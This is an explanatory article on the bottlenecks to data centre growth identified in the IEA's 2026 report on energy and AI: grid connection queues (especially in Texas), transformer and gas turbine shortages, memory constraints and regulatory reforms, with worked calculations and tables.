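# The bottlenecks limiting data centre growth, as identified by the International Energy Agency in 2026

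## What did the IEA publish, and what did it find?

The International Energy Agency (IEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Paris that collects energy data, publishes projections and advises governments on energy policy. It has 32 member countries, including the United States, Japan and much of Europe, and 14 association countries, including China and India. On 16 April 2026 it published *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, a report on artificial intelligence (AI) and electricity by Spencer, Singh and colleagues. Much of the report concerns data centres, which are buildings full of computer servers, with the power supply and cooling they need. AI-focused data centres hold large numbers of servers with accelerators, which are chips specialised for the parallel calculations used in AI. Companies use these data centres to train AI models and to run the models for customers.

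The 2026 report is a sequel to the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025), which estimated how much electricity data centres need, how the energy industry could supply it, and what AI could do for that industry. The new report updates those estimates and addresses eleven questions that had become pressing since then. Bottlenecks, the shortages and delays that hold data centres back, are only one of its subjects. Most of the figures on them are in a section of about two pages on physical constraints and a later chapter on data centres that generate their own power.

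Thomas Spencer and Siddharth Singh led the work, as they had in 2025. The people who commented on drafts include employees of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, GE Vernova (which makes gas turbines) and Hitachi Energy (which makes transformers). These companies know the shortages first-hand, but they also buy or sell the scarce goods, which is a reason to check the source of each number.

The PDF of Spencer and colleagues' report has changed slightly since it came out. A copy from October 2026 lists one more contributor, Michael Drtil, than a copy from May. The contents list and page numbers are the same, and the opening pages don't mention a revision. In August, the IEA's web summary still had the same headline figures as the May copy. The agency most likely corrected a credit without changing the findings.

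### Electricity use in 2025 and 2030

The IEA estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50%. World electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's press release, *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025, even with tightening bottlenecks*. In the agency's central projection, the Base Case, data centre use roughly doubles to about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of the world's electricity. The agency's World Energy Outlook of November 2026 projects slightly more for that year, roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

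Two units recur in all of this. A gigawatt (GW) measures power, the rate at which something draws electricity at a given moment. A terawatt-hour measures energy, the amount it draws over time, and equals 1,000 gigawatt-hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so a load of one gigawatt that never switches off uses 8.76 TWh in a year. To go the other way, divide:

485 TWh = 485,000 GWh, and 485,000 GWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 55 GW

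The world's data centres therefore drew about 55 GW on average in 2025. They used around 70 TWh more than in 2024, which added 8 GW to their average draw. The reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania whose output Microsoft has agreed to buy has a capacity of about 0.835 GW. Meeting that one year's growth would take nine or ten such reactors running without a break.

Data centres do not run at full power all the time. In one of their cost calculations, Spencer and colleagues assume that the average load is 70% of the maximum. On that assumption, a 1 GW data centre uses about 6.1 TWh a year, compared with 8.76 TWh if it ran constantly at full power. The difference matters for the grid because whoever supplies the data centre must still be able to deliver the full gigawatt when it is needed.

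The IEA's growth figures differ between documents because of rounding. The executive summary gives growth of 17%, while the first chapter gives "more than 15%" and a total of "almost 500" TWh. Slides that Natalie Kauf of the IEA presented in June 2026 say "almost 20%" beside a chart labelled +17% (Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*). Adding 70 TWh to the agency's 2024 figure of around 415 TWh gives 485 TWh, an increase of 16.9%. The IEA also gives an approximate figure for data centres' share of world electricity in 2025, "slightly more than 1.5%".

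All of these figures are estimates, and Spencer and colleagues describe the data on the sector as patchy. Their model estimates electricity use from computer-industry figures on the number of servers that manufacturers ship. When they wrote, they had no reported figures for 2025 from the hyperscalers, the few companies that run very large data centres. They did have 2024 figures for four of them. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta together used 110 TWh that year, 20% more than in 2023, though the analysts had to derive Amazon's electricity use from figures on its water demand. It seems safe to conclude that data centres' electricity use grew fast, at several times the rate of electricity demand in general, but the exact figure of 17% is less certain.

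Most of the growth came from AI. Spencer and colleagues project that AI-focused data centres will use around 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times as much as in 2025. That implies about 150 TWh in 2025 and, since their electricity use grew by 50% that year, about 100 TWh in 2024. By this rough estimate, AI-focused data centres accounted for about two thirds of the increase in data centre electricity use in 2025, though they used less than a third of the total. The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen by a factor of ten or more each year, but use has grown faster still, and people have moved on to tasks that need more energy. Generating a video, or having an AI agent work through a job in many steps, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

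Capital spending by five large technology companies, most of it on data centres, exceeded $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects it to rise by another 75% in 2026. This spending is greater than global investment in oil and natural gas production.

Electricity use probably jumped in 2025, even as the things needed to build and power data centres were getting scarcer, because shortages take years to affect new data centres. A data centre that opened in 2025 uses a grid connection and equipment that its developer secured years earlier, so a shortage that begins in 2025 mostly affects the data centres of 2027 and after. The projections are consistent with this explanation. The projection for 2030 was 945 TWh in the 2025 report, as a peer reviewer of that report points out in the newsletter post *The IEA Weighs in*, and is 950 TWh in the new one. Between the two reports, investment boomed and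 the list of planned projects grew, which would normally justify a much higher number. Spencer and colleagues kept theirs almost unchanged because they judged that physical and financial obstacles would hold back growth in the near term.

### One data centre, from plan to operation

The example of a developer who wants to open a 100-megawatt (0.1-gigawatt) AI data centre shows where the obstacles lie.

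The developer first needs a site and permission from the local authorities to build on it. Planning offices in many places are struggling to keep up with a surge in applications. Residents may object, often because they fear higher electricity bills or environmental damage, and some projects end at this stage.

The developer next asks the grid operator for a connection and joins the connection queue, the list of projects waiting for permission to connect. The operator must study whether the network can carry the new load securely and which lines or substations it has to upgrade first. Power plants need the same kind of study before they connect, so they compete with data centres for the time of the same engineers and regulators.

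A data centre can't use a grid connection without transformers. Power travels long distances at high voltage, and transformers lower the voltage in steps to a level that servers can use. The grid company needs transformers for its upgrades and the developer needs more on the site, and both order from manufacturers with long waiting lists.

Utilities may also need to build new power plants to keep up with demand. If the wait for a grid connection is too long, developers may build their own plants next to the servers. In the United States, both often choose natural gas, but the manufacturers of the gas turbines they need have full order books.

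A developer with land, permits and power can still lack enough servers to fill a data centre. Each accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data quickly. In the last production stage, called advanced packaging, the manufacturer joins the processor and memory and encloses them. Packaging capacity was short in 2025, and memory has become short since.

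Spencer and colleagues estimate that a cutting-edge AI data centre, including computing equipment, costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, five to ten times as much as a nuclear power plant. A 100-megawatt data centre would therefore cost $4 billion to $5 billion. The largest technology companies used to pay for such projects with cash from their business. In 2026 their investment will use up almost all of that cash, so they are borrowing more, and their projects increasingly depend on lenders' and shareholders' views of AI's prospects.

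Spencer and colleagues give these waiting times for the main items, in part from market analysts such as the consultancy Wood Mackenzie:

| Item | Time |
|---|---|
| Data centre, from start to delivery | one to two years |
| Transformer | two to three years on average |
| Gas turbine | around five years, in some cases more |
| Grid connection | as long as five to ten years in many places |
| New chip factory | about two years before it operates |

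The rows are not quite comparable. The transformer figure is an average, whereas the grid connection figure is how long the wait can get, and many projects will connect sooner. The two years for chip factories is how long the industry needs to relieve a chip shortage by building more capacity, rather than a delivery time for something data centre developers order.

A developer can apply for a connection, order transformers and start on the building at the same time, so the total wait is the time the slowest item takes, not the sum of the rows. Speeding up the other items does not shorten it. If the building takes two years and the connection five, the finished data centre stands idle for three years unless the developer delays construction or finds another source of power.

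Economists call the scarcest or slowest input the binding constraint, because it sets the pace and more of any other input would not speed things up. Easing that constraint raises output only until another input runs short. For example, if a workshop makes bicycles from one frame and two wheels each, and receives 100 frames and 300 wheels this month, it can finish 100 bicycles. More wheels would not help, because frames are the binding constraint. If the frame supplier doubles deliveries to 200, output rises only to 150, because the workshop then runs out of wheels.

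Spencer and colleagues describe two inputs as binding constraints. They say high-end memory began to constrain the production of AI servers in this way in the second half of 2025 and the beginning of 2026. In some areas, slow grid connections have also made the availability of electricity a binding constraint on new data centres. Both constraints can apply at once, because memory limits how many AI servers the world can make in a year, while the grid limits where their owners can switch them on.

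### Which bottlenecks were new in 2026

The IEA had named several of these obstacles in 2025. It wrote that connection queues were already long in many key regions, and that several jurisdictions had temporarily stopped accepting new data centres while grid operators worked through their backlog. It estimated from a site-by-site analysis of planned projects that grid constraints could delay around 20% of the data centre capacity due for construction by 2030. It also reported growing order backlogs at transformer manufacturers and warned about minerals that come from very few countries, such as gallium, a metal used in electronics. China refines 95% of the world's gallium, and data centres could need up to 10% of today's supply in 2030.

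By April 2026 the shortages of energy equipment had got worse. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, to their highest level in 25 years, and waiting times lengthened as buyers rushed to reserve places in the queue. The IEA reports that advanced chip manufacturing has tightened too, and that the number of applications is increasingly straining planning and regulatory systems. It also treats public opposition as a growing problem.

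The shortage of high-bandwidth memory developed in the six months or so before the report came out, and the IEA expects it to last at least until the end of 2027. A bottleneck this large can appear between one annual report and the next, which is a reason for caution about any list of bottlenecks, including this one. Spencer and colleagues already identify helium, which chipmakers need for cooling and cannot replace, as a possible next bottleneck. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before the war in the Middle East damaged its plants in 2026.

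The main change in finance is its scale. The agency's projection implies investment of $3.9 trillion in data centres between 2026 and 2030, more than the AI companies can pay for from their own funds. From about October 2025, investors grew warier of this spending, and the share prices of the large data centre companies stopped rising. But shares in the makers of memory and other advanced chips kept rising because those chips were in short supply.

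## Why can a grid connection take five to ten years?

A grid connection can take five to ten years, according to the IEA. Most of that time goes on studying the network and then building the new lines and substations the studies show are needed, sometimes far from the site. The cable to the site usually takes up little of it.

### From application to switch-on

The developer first tells the local utility or grid operator where the data centre will be, the maximum power it will need, and the date it will start needing it. Until recently, few users were big enough to need a special procedure. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid in most of the state, set up an interim procedure in 2022 because more large users were asking to connect at short notice. The state's regulator approved permanent rules only in May 2025, according to ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection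 Process Q&A* (2025).

Engineers then add the new load to a computer model of the network. They check whether any line or transformer would overload, or the voltage would sag, at peak demand and after the sudden loss of a line or power plant. They also need to know how the load behaves from second to second. An AI data centre's demand can change abruptly because thousands of chips start and stop work together. The IEA cites one block of an AI training centre whose demand rose from 6 to 30 megawatts (MW) in a quarter of a second. Such swings can disturb other customers' supply, and in July ERCOT (2026) listed a model of this behaviour among the items most applicants must submit.

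The studies stall partly because each depends on the ones before it. Suppose a line has 300 MW to spare and three developers in turn each ask for 200 MW. The first request fits, but the second brings the total to 400 MW, so it needs a new line. Engineers then study the third on the assumption that the new line exists. If the first developer drops out, the second fits on the old line, the third needs the new one, and the engineers have to redo both studies. According to Mondaq's *ERCOT's Proposed Batch Zero Process*, ERCOT used to assess large users one after another, and studying many at once should reduce delays.

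The study identifies the upgrades needed, and the type of connection charge determines who pays for them. A "shallow" charge covers only the link between the site and the grid, while a "deep" one also covers reinforcements further into the network that the new user makes necessary. According to the IEA, Ireland and Singapore charge data centres only for the direct connection, while the grid operators PJM, in the eastern United States, and CAISO, in California, also charge for applicable grid upgrades. Germany may add a contribution linked to capacity. Shallow charges leave other customers to pay for the reinforcements, which causes political trouble later. Deep charges can be high enough to make a developer withdraw, and engineers then have to reassess the projects behind it in the queue.

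Permits and construction take longest. A new transmission line in advanced economies takes four to eight years to build, according to the IEA's 2025 report. Substations also need transformers, which have their own waiting lists. With a year or two of study beforehand, the total is roughly the five to ten years that the agency reports for connections. A developer who finds a substation with spare capacity, and so doesn't need a new line, can connect much sooner.

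New power plants go through the same steps, with the same engineers and regulators. In January 2026 the Texas queue for new supply held 225 GW of wind and solar, 57 GW of gas (twice as much as in April 2025) and more battery capacity than any other single technology. Whether a line overloads depends on where power enters the network as well as where it leaves, so a new power plant can change whether connecting a nearby data centre would overload a line, and vice versa.

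### The Texas queue

The IEA uses Texas as its example because ERCOT publishes clear figures on both queues. In December 2024 large users, about three quarters of them data centres, were asking to connect 63 GW. That figure rose to 130 GW in April 2025 and to over 230 GW in January 2026. The highest demand ERCOT has ever met is 85 GW. New supply is arriving far more slowly. About 23 GW of generating capacity joined the grid between 2024 and 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*.

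The queue has doubled again since January. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) records a slight fall in February and early March, when some developers cancelled projects. The utility Oncor then submitted many requests from its customers, which took the total past 410 GW by the start of April, according to RTO Insider's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue Hits 410 GW* (2026). ERCOT puts the queue at about 474 GW for June 2026, more than five times its record peak demand. Data centres account for around 90% of the queue.

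Very little of this is close to using power. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* breaks down the April total of 445.8 GW, which covers projects planned up to 2033:

| Stage in April 2026 | GW | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| No study submitted to ERCOT | 321 | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Met the applicable planning requirements | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to switch on, not yet operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
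| Operating | 5.9 | 1.3% |

The IEA's world projection gives a sense of how much of the queue can be real. In its Base Case, the world's data centres use 950 TWh in 2030, an average draw of 108 GW. Data centres use on average between 57% and 75% of the capacity they reserve, so they would need perhaps 145 to 190 GW of connections. Developers have requested about 427 GW for data centres in the Texas queue alone. Even allowing for projects with dates after 2030, that is more than twice the capacity the whole world would need under the IEA's projection.

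### Why developers ask for more than they will build

A developer who needs one data centre but doesn't know which utility will respond first has good reason to apply to several and build wherever power is available soonest. The same project then appears in several queues, or several times in one queue. Energy Central's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* attributes many of the Texas requests to hyperscalers shopping around this way and calls them "phantom" loads.

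Other requests are speculative. Data Center Frontier points out that a project can have land, an announced size and a place in the queue but lack the finance, engineering work or committed customer it would need to open. The developer may hope to find the customer later, since a site with a connection is worth far more than one without. Long waits encourage speculative requests because they make a place in the queue more valuable and mean that everyone has to apply earlier.

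Individual requests are also very large. According to Henry's *Large Load Update*, the Texas queue stood at just over 200 GW in October 2025, with 80 projects requesting more than 1 GW each and most developers aiming to start up by the second quarter of 2028. To meet every request, ERCOT would have had to supply new customers with more than twice its record peak demand, most of it within three years.

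If planners assume that every project in the connection queue will be built, they may leave other customers paying for lines and power plants meant for data centres that never open. If they assume too few will be built, the data centres that do go ahead will lack power when they are ready.

PJM's customers may already be paying for capacity to meet demand that will never exist. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants in advance to be available in a future year, and it buys more capacity when it forecasts higher peak demand. In the two latest auctions covered by the IEA, the price reached the regulatory cap. The independent market monitor named projected data centre demand as a key cause, though delays to new power plants and lower official ratings for some gas plants also contributed. The IEA warns that PJM's forecasts may include duplicate and speculative requests. PJM has since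 lowered its projection for 2026, but its long-term projections keep rising.

Electricity traders seem to doubt that much of the Texas queue will connect. In March 2026, prices for power to be delivered in north Texas in the years up to 2030 were fairly flat, apart from large seasonal swings. If traders had expected even half of the queue to connect by then, prices for the later years would surely have been much higher. The IEA gives the inflated queue as one explanation for the flat prices, along with the price of gas, new state rules for large users, and fast growth in solar, wind and batteries.

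### Capacity that data centres reserve and don't use

Data centres that do get built also tend to reserve more capacity than they use. The Electric Power Research Institute, a US research organisation, found that the hyperscale sites it examined used an average of 75% of their grid-connected capacity over a year. The smaller colocation sites, whose owners rent out space for other companies' servers, used an average of 57%.

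These figures are easy to confuse with another measure, the load factor, which describes how steady a customer's demand is:

Load factor = average load ÷ peak load

Capacity utilisation = average load ÷ connected capacity

A data centre with a 100 MW connection might draw 57 MW on average and 70 MW at its busiest. Its load factor, the average draw divided by the peak, is 81%, which is high. Power companies like steady customers because they can spread the fixed cost of lines and power plants over more units of electricity. But the data centre's capacity utilisation, the average draw divided by the connection size, is only 57%, and the grid operator has to keep 30 MW available that the data centre never uses.

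The IEA puts data centres' load factors at 75% to 90%. Dividing utilisation by load factor gives the peak load as a share of the connection. The colocation sites would peak at 63% to 76%, leaving 24% to 37% of their reserved capacity idle even at the busiest moment of the year. The hyperscale sites would peak at 83% to 100%, which leaves much less to reclaim. This calculation is rough because the load factors come from large data centres in Britain and the utilisation figures come from a different sample.

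Owners have sensible reasons to reserve more grid capacity than they need. They install servers in stages, so a new data centre may need years to reach its full load. They don't know how much computing their customers will want, and if they ask for too little, they may have to queue again for the rest. Some spare capacity also lets a data centre absorb sudden jumps in load without overloading its equipment. But the grid company may build a bigger network than anyone needs, and on a congested grid, unused reservations can prevent a factory, a housing development or another data centre from connecting.

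### Deposits, readiness tests and deadlines

The simplest remedy is to charge for a place in the queue. Texas does this under Senate Bill 6, a state law of June 2025 that covers electricity users of 75 MW or more. Applicants must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that they control the site and disclose whether they have requested a similar connection elsewhere in Texas. The fee should deter applicants who have little more than an option on some land. It will have little effect on a company planning a 100 MW AI data centre for $4 billion to $5 billion, because it adds only about 0.002% to the cost. Developers also don't have to disclose applications in other states, such as Ohio.

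The Texas queue has more than tripled since the law passed, but that isn't a fair test of the law because it left much of the detail to the state's regulator, which did not expect to finish its rules until late 2026, according to Energy Central.

Other grid operators are replacing "first come, first served" with "first ready, first connected", so a project that has land, permits and money can connect before one that applied earlier. "Ready" is hard to define, because developers will meet whatever test the operator sets as cheaply as they can. If the operator requires a lease, for example, they will sign one. Firm contracts with customers or orders for equipment are much better evidence, but they require a developer to commit large sums before knowing when the power will come. The biggest technology companies can afford that risk more easily than smaller firms.

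Readiness tests don't stop data centres from reserving more capacity than they need. To address this, the IEA suggests "use it or lose it" rules, under which a grid operator takes back capacity that a customer has left unused. The deadline is hard to set, because one that comes too early takes power from a data centre that is filling up normally and will soon need it, while one that comes too late leaves capacity idle for years. The agency therefore also wants developers to share better data on how quickly their load will grow.

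Virginia is using prices for a similar purpose. From January 2027, users above 25 MW with load factors over 75% will fall into a new rate class with minimum demand charges, exit fees and long-term commitments. A company that reserves far more than it uses will have to pay for at least part of the difference. Charging for unused capacity seems more promising than setting a deadline, because owners can decide how much spare capacity is worth paying for.

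Some jurisdictions also prioritise projects that avoid congested parts of the network, publish data on where capacity is available, or penalise grid operators as well as developers for missing deadlines. These measures help to share out the existing grid's capacity but don't add to it.

### Connecting for all but a few hours a year

Engineers size a grid for the hours of highest demand, so it has spare capacity for most of the year. Non-firm connections use that capacity. The data centre connects sooner and, in return, accepts that the grid operator can reduce its power supply when the grid is strained.

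The IEA calculated in 2025 that current electricity systems would have room for all the new data centre capacity it expects up to 2035 if data centres were flexible for between 0.1% and 1% of the hours in a year, or about 9 to 88 hours. A particular substation may still lack room, however, because the calculation covers whole electricity systems. The hours when flexibility is needed may well also come together in one heatwave or cold spell, when a data centre would have to cut back for much of a day.

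Data centres can reduce their demand on the grid in several ways. They can switch to on-site batteries or generators, turn down the cooling briefly, or postpone computing tasks and move them to other regions. The IEA thinks data centres worldwide could have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030. Data centres will need many of these batteries anyway to smooth the rapid swings in AI workloads, so batteries are probably the easiest source of flexibility.

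Moving or postponing the computing is harder. In a colocation data centre, the tenants schedule the work, so the owner may not know which tasks could wait. Owners also promise customers uninterrupted service and may face strict penalties if they fail to provide it. The IEA suggests that customers could label tasks by urgency and agree in advance how long each may wait, and that grid operators should specify how long cuts can last and under what conditions.

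Shutting down also costs a data centre's owner far more than it saves in electricity. Consider again a 100 MW AI data centre that cost $4.5 billion. If it runs at 70% of its maximum load on average, it uses about 613,000 megawatt-hours a year. At $60 per megawatt-hour, a price that large industrial users pay in some of the cheaper US states, its annual electricity bill is about $37 million. Spreading the capital cost over five years, a plausible assumption for AI chips, adds $900 million a year. Shutting down for 1% of the time would save less than $0.4 million in electricity and waste about $9 million of capital. To make up for that, a grid operator would have to pay nearly $1,500 for each megawatt-hour the data centre did not use, about 25 times the normal price.

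A faster connection is worth far more to the owner than any likely payment for cutting demand, so the IEA expects it to attract developers more strongly. On the same figures, a finished data centre that waits a year for power wastes $900 million of capital, a hundred times the annual cost of being flexible. The offer of a faster connection has to be credible, because a developer who would get a firm connection almost as soon has no reason to accept interruptions.

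### Where the reforms stood in late 2026

US federal rules on connecting large users were still unsettled. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, found that the major grid operators' rules appeared inadequate for data centres and ordered the operators to justify or change them. The order stopped short of what the Trump administration had wanted, but *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) describes it as putting the operators on a "short leash". Commissioner David LaCerte said that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to find them, according to *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026).

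The operators filed their proposals on 16 November. PJM wants to study large users and power plants together in a single one-year review, Howland (2026) reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. That would directly address how the supply and demand queues affect each other, but it would not shorten the construction that follows. Other operators focused on flexible demand, users who bring their own generating capacity, and clearer costs. The proposals need FERC's approval.

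FERC's decisions so far suggest that it prefers voluntary flexibility. In October it rejected most of a PJM plan to cut supply to large users who had not secured matching new generation. FERC said the plan intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). But it has approved a non-firm service for large users at the Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States (Utility Dive, *Data Centers and the US Grid*). In an opinion piece, *What data center developers need to know about FERC's large load directives*, the electrical engineer Savalia (2026) predicts that customers prepared to be flexible will get power faster.

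Texas manages its own grid, largely outside FERC's control, and has changed its procedure more radically. According to ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026), Texas is replacing one-by-one studies with a joint study of many projects, called Batch Zero, which the state regulator approved on 18 June. In the example of the three developers on one line, engineers would study all three projects together and divide the capacity among them. ERCOT (2026) noted that no other US grid operator had used batches to allocate capacity to large users. The original timetable ran from July 2026 to April 2027.

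Governor Greg Abbott interrupted the process within weeks. On 3 August he told ERCOT to verify data centre projects before taking any of them further, according to ERCOT's *Update Regarding Batch Zero Timelines and Processes* (2026). ERCOT stopped classifying and studying projects for the batch and would not let new large users switch on in the meantime, according to Interconnection.fyi. It also began collecting information on ownership, water use, onsite generation, public subsidies and effects on local communities. Projects that failed to disclose this information could lose access to the grid, according to Patel (2026) in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*. The research firm BNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of demand and cost projects up to $15 billion, according to Patel (2026) in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*.

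An audit of this kind may remove many phantom projects, but it also delays the real ones, which is hard to justify when ERCOT could have required the same information with each application. Some work resumed fairly soon. On 3 September ERCOT gave utilities conditional decisions on which projects belonged in Batch Zero (Baker Botts, *ERCOT Batch Zero*, 2026). It aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*, 2026). State environmental regulators had started reviewing data centre permits again by mid-November (Rains, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*, 2026), though a permit does not secure a grid connection.

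Europe's main initiative is the European Grids Package, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to strengthen network planning and speed up permits and connections. The European Parliament and the member states must approve its legislative parts, and any new lines would take years after that. The package is therefore unlikely to do much for data centres due to open before 2030.

Britain started earlier, in April 2025, when the energy regulator, Ofgem, approved a plan by the National Energy System Operator to abandon "first come, first served". The operator announced the reordered queue that December. Projects must show they are ready, for example by having rights to the land. Power plants and batteries must also fit the government's plan for how much of each technology the country needs and where. Data centres face only the readiness test, so the reform is likely to remove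 fewer of their speculative requests than those of power plants.

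## Why are transformers and gas turbines in short supply?

Transformers and gas turbines are scarce because orders have grown much faster than manufacturers can expand production. Data centres account for only part of the growth in orders. Utilities also need transformers to replace old ones and connect new power plants. Buyers outside the United States ordered more than half of the gas turbines sold in 2025, and data centres there have mostly contributed little to rising electricity demand.

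### From the high-voltage grid to the chip

Grids carry power at high voltage because less of it turns into heat on the way. The heat lost in a wire rises with the square of the current, and a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current:

Power = voltage × current

Heat lost = current² × resistance

For simplicity, this example ignores the fact that grids spread power over three wires. Supplying the same 100 MW data centre at 400 volts, the standard voltage inside data centres, would take a current of 250,000 amperes. At 138,000 volts, a common transmission voltage in Texas, it would take about 725 amperes. The current is 345 times larger at the lower voltage, so the same wire would lose about 119,000 times as much energy as heat.

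A transformer converts one voltage to the other. It has two coils of wire around a shared steel core. Alternating current in the first coil magnetises the core in one direction and then the other, 50 or 60 times a second, and this changing magnetism produces a voltage in the second coil. The number of turns in each coil sets the result:

Output voltage ÷ input voltage = turns in second coil ÷ turns in first coil

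A transformer with 1,000 turns in its first coil and 100 in its second reduces 138,000 volts to 13,800. A large data centre typically has such a transformer at its substation, and smaller ones near the servers lower the voltage to about 400. Power supplies then convert the alternating current to the direct current that chips need, and converters beside the chips reduce the voltage to around one volt.

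### Why a transformer takes two to three years

Most of the two to three years is probably spent waiting for a place in a factory's schedule. The IEA says factories find it hard to produce more because grain-oriented steel and skilled labour are in short supply.

Transformer cores are made of grain-oriented steel, which few mills produce. Steel consists of small crystals, each of which magnetises more easily in one direction than in others. In ordinary steel the crystals point in all directions, but steelmakers can line them up through a demanding sequence of rolling and heating. A core made of this aligned steel wastes much less energy each time its magnetism reverses. Because that happens a hundred or more times a second for decades, manufacturers can't simply switch to ordinary steel when grain-oriented steel runs short.

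The IEA says the shortage of power engineers, site technicians and other skilled workers is severe and global, and gives transformer manufacturing as an example. Factories build large transformers to order, and much of the winding and insulating is manual work that takes a long time to learn. A manufacturer that adds a production line therefore has to find people with these skills to run it.

Components can cause delays too. A high-voltage transformer needs bushings, the insulated fittings that carry a live conductor through its metal casing. In October 2026 GE Vernova, which makes both transformers and gas turbines, agreed to buy Trench Group, one of its bushing suppliers, for $9 billion. Trench has about $5 billion in orders and framework agreements, some running into the 2030s, according to GE Vernova (2026). That is roughly four years of sales at its present rate. The purchase should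 secure GE Vernova's own supply, but it won't in itself increase bushing production. A new Trench plant in North Carolina will add some capacity for high-voltage equipment, and should start making parts for 765,000-volt lines in late 2027.

Data centres compete with much larger groups of customers for all this equipment. Every wind farm, solar farm and battery in the Texas queue needs transformers to raise its output to the grid's voltage. Grid companies need transformers for new substations and to replace ageing units, and factories need them as they switch from fuel to electricity.

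Hyperscale data centres seem to have been a small but fast-growing part of the electrical equipment market in 2025, judging by GE Vernova's orders. They ordered $900 million of the company's electrical equipment between January and October, compared with $600 million in all of 2024, according to Utility Dive. At the end of 2025, the company's backlog of undelivered electrical equipment for all customers was about $30 billion, according to Business Wire. The comparison is rough because the orders cover ten months while the backlog built up over years, and the order figures leave out equipment that utilities buy to serve data centres.

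Manufacturers are expanding, but they don't expect to catch up soon. Siemens Energy has raised its transformer capacity by 20% and has a backlog of €42 billion in grid equipment, according to the IEA. In December 2025, GE Vernova expected its electrical backlog to double to $60 billion by the end of 2028. Unless that increase comes mainly from higher prices or acquisitions, new orders will have exceeded deliveries, and customers will wait at least as long in 2028 as they do now.

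### The rush to order gas turbines

A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it, and uses the resulting hot gas to drive a generator. Heavy-duty turbines for power stations can produce hundreds of megawatts each. Smaller "aeroderivative" turbines, adapted from jet engines, start quickly and suit developers who want a power plant beside the data centre. It is hard to increase production of either type quickly. The hottest blades can work in gas above the melting point of their own metal, so they need special alloys and internal cooling channels, and few foundries can cast them.

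Gas turbine orders rose 70% in 2025 to their second-highest level on record. The IEA's figure covers turbines for all purposes, although Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* wrongly describes it as a rise in orders for turbines "to power data centres".

According to the IEA, buyers outside the United States placed nearly 60% of gas turbine orders in 2025 and ordered a third more than in 2024. Data centres were a major reason for growing electricity demand in only a few of these buyers' countries, such as Ireland and Malaysia. US buyers ordered about 54 GW. Analysts could trace around 10% of that directly to data centres, and another 24 GW was for states where data centres already use a lot of power or their use is growing fast. Orders also rose sharply in states with few data centres, as utilities prepared for new factories and for more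 electric heating and transport.

The IEA doesn't print a world total in gigawatts, but its other figures imply one. If 54 GW was a little over 40% of all orders, the total was about 130 GW. Working backwards from the growth rates gives an estimate for 2024:

| Orders (GW) | 2024, estimated | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 19 | 54 | 35 |
| Rest of the world | 57 | 76 | 19 |
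| World | 76 | 130 | 54 |

The manufacturers' own figures suggest that 130 GW is about right. GE Vernova alone had signed contracts for 18 GW in the last quarter of 2025 with three weeks still to go, according to Business Wire. Between April and June 2026, it signed another 20 GW and Siemens Energy booked 15 GW, the energy writer Jaffe (2026) reported. Those April to June figures amount to an annual rate of 140 GW for the two companies. However, GE Vernova's 20 GW includes reservations as well as firm orders, and the pace may have picked up since 2025.

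The IEA concludes that data centres were not the main driver of the surge in turbine orders worldwide. The estimate supports this, though more strongly for total orders than for their growth. Analysts traced about 5 GW of turbines, or 4% of world orders, to data centres. Adding all 24 GW from the states with heavy data centre demand brings the share to 23%. But US orders nearly tripled and accounted for about two thirds of the worldwide increase. Data centres would explain just over half of that increase if all 29 GW were for them and none of it would have been ordered in a year like 2024. Neither condition is plausible, since Texas and Virginia also have growing populations and industries, and their utilities bought turbines before the AI boom. Data centres' true share of the increase is probably well below half.

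Data centres may also have had an indirect effect that order books cannot show. The IEA writes that a "scarcity mentality" has taken hold, with companies hurrying to secure turbines before waits and prices rise further. A utility in a country with few data centres may have ordered early because it expected American technology companies to take the remaining places in the queue. Long queues for grid connections encourage early applications in the same way.

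### How long the backlog would take to clear

The leading manufacturers can make 50 to 60 GW of gas turbines a year. If customers ordered about 130 GW in 2025, orders exceeded that capacity by 70 to 80 GW, which is more than those manufacturers can make in a year. The backlog grew by somewhat less than this because the order total includes orders placed with smaller manufacturers, whose output is not counted in the 50 to 60 GW.

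Backlogs have kept growing since the IEA's report came out. By the summer of 2026, the three largest manufacturers had about 220 GW between them, using the figures that Jaffe collected:

| Manufacturer | Backlog, mid-2026 | Expansion plan |
|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 116 GW, including reservations | 20 GW a year by mid-2026, 24 GW by 2028 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW | average of 22 GW a year in 2025–27, 30 GW by 2028–30 |
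| Mitsubishi Heavy Industries | 35 GW, large turbines only | 30% more capacity |

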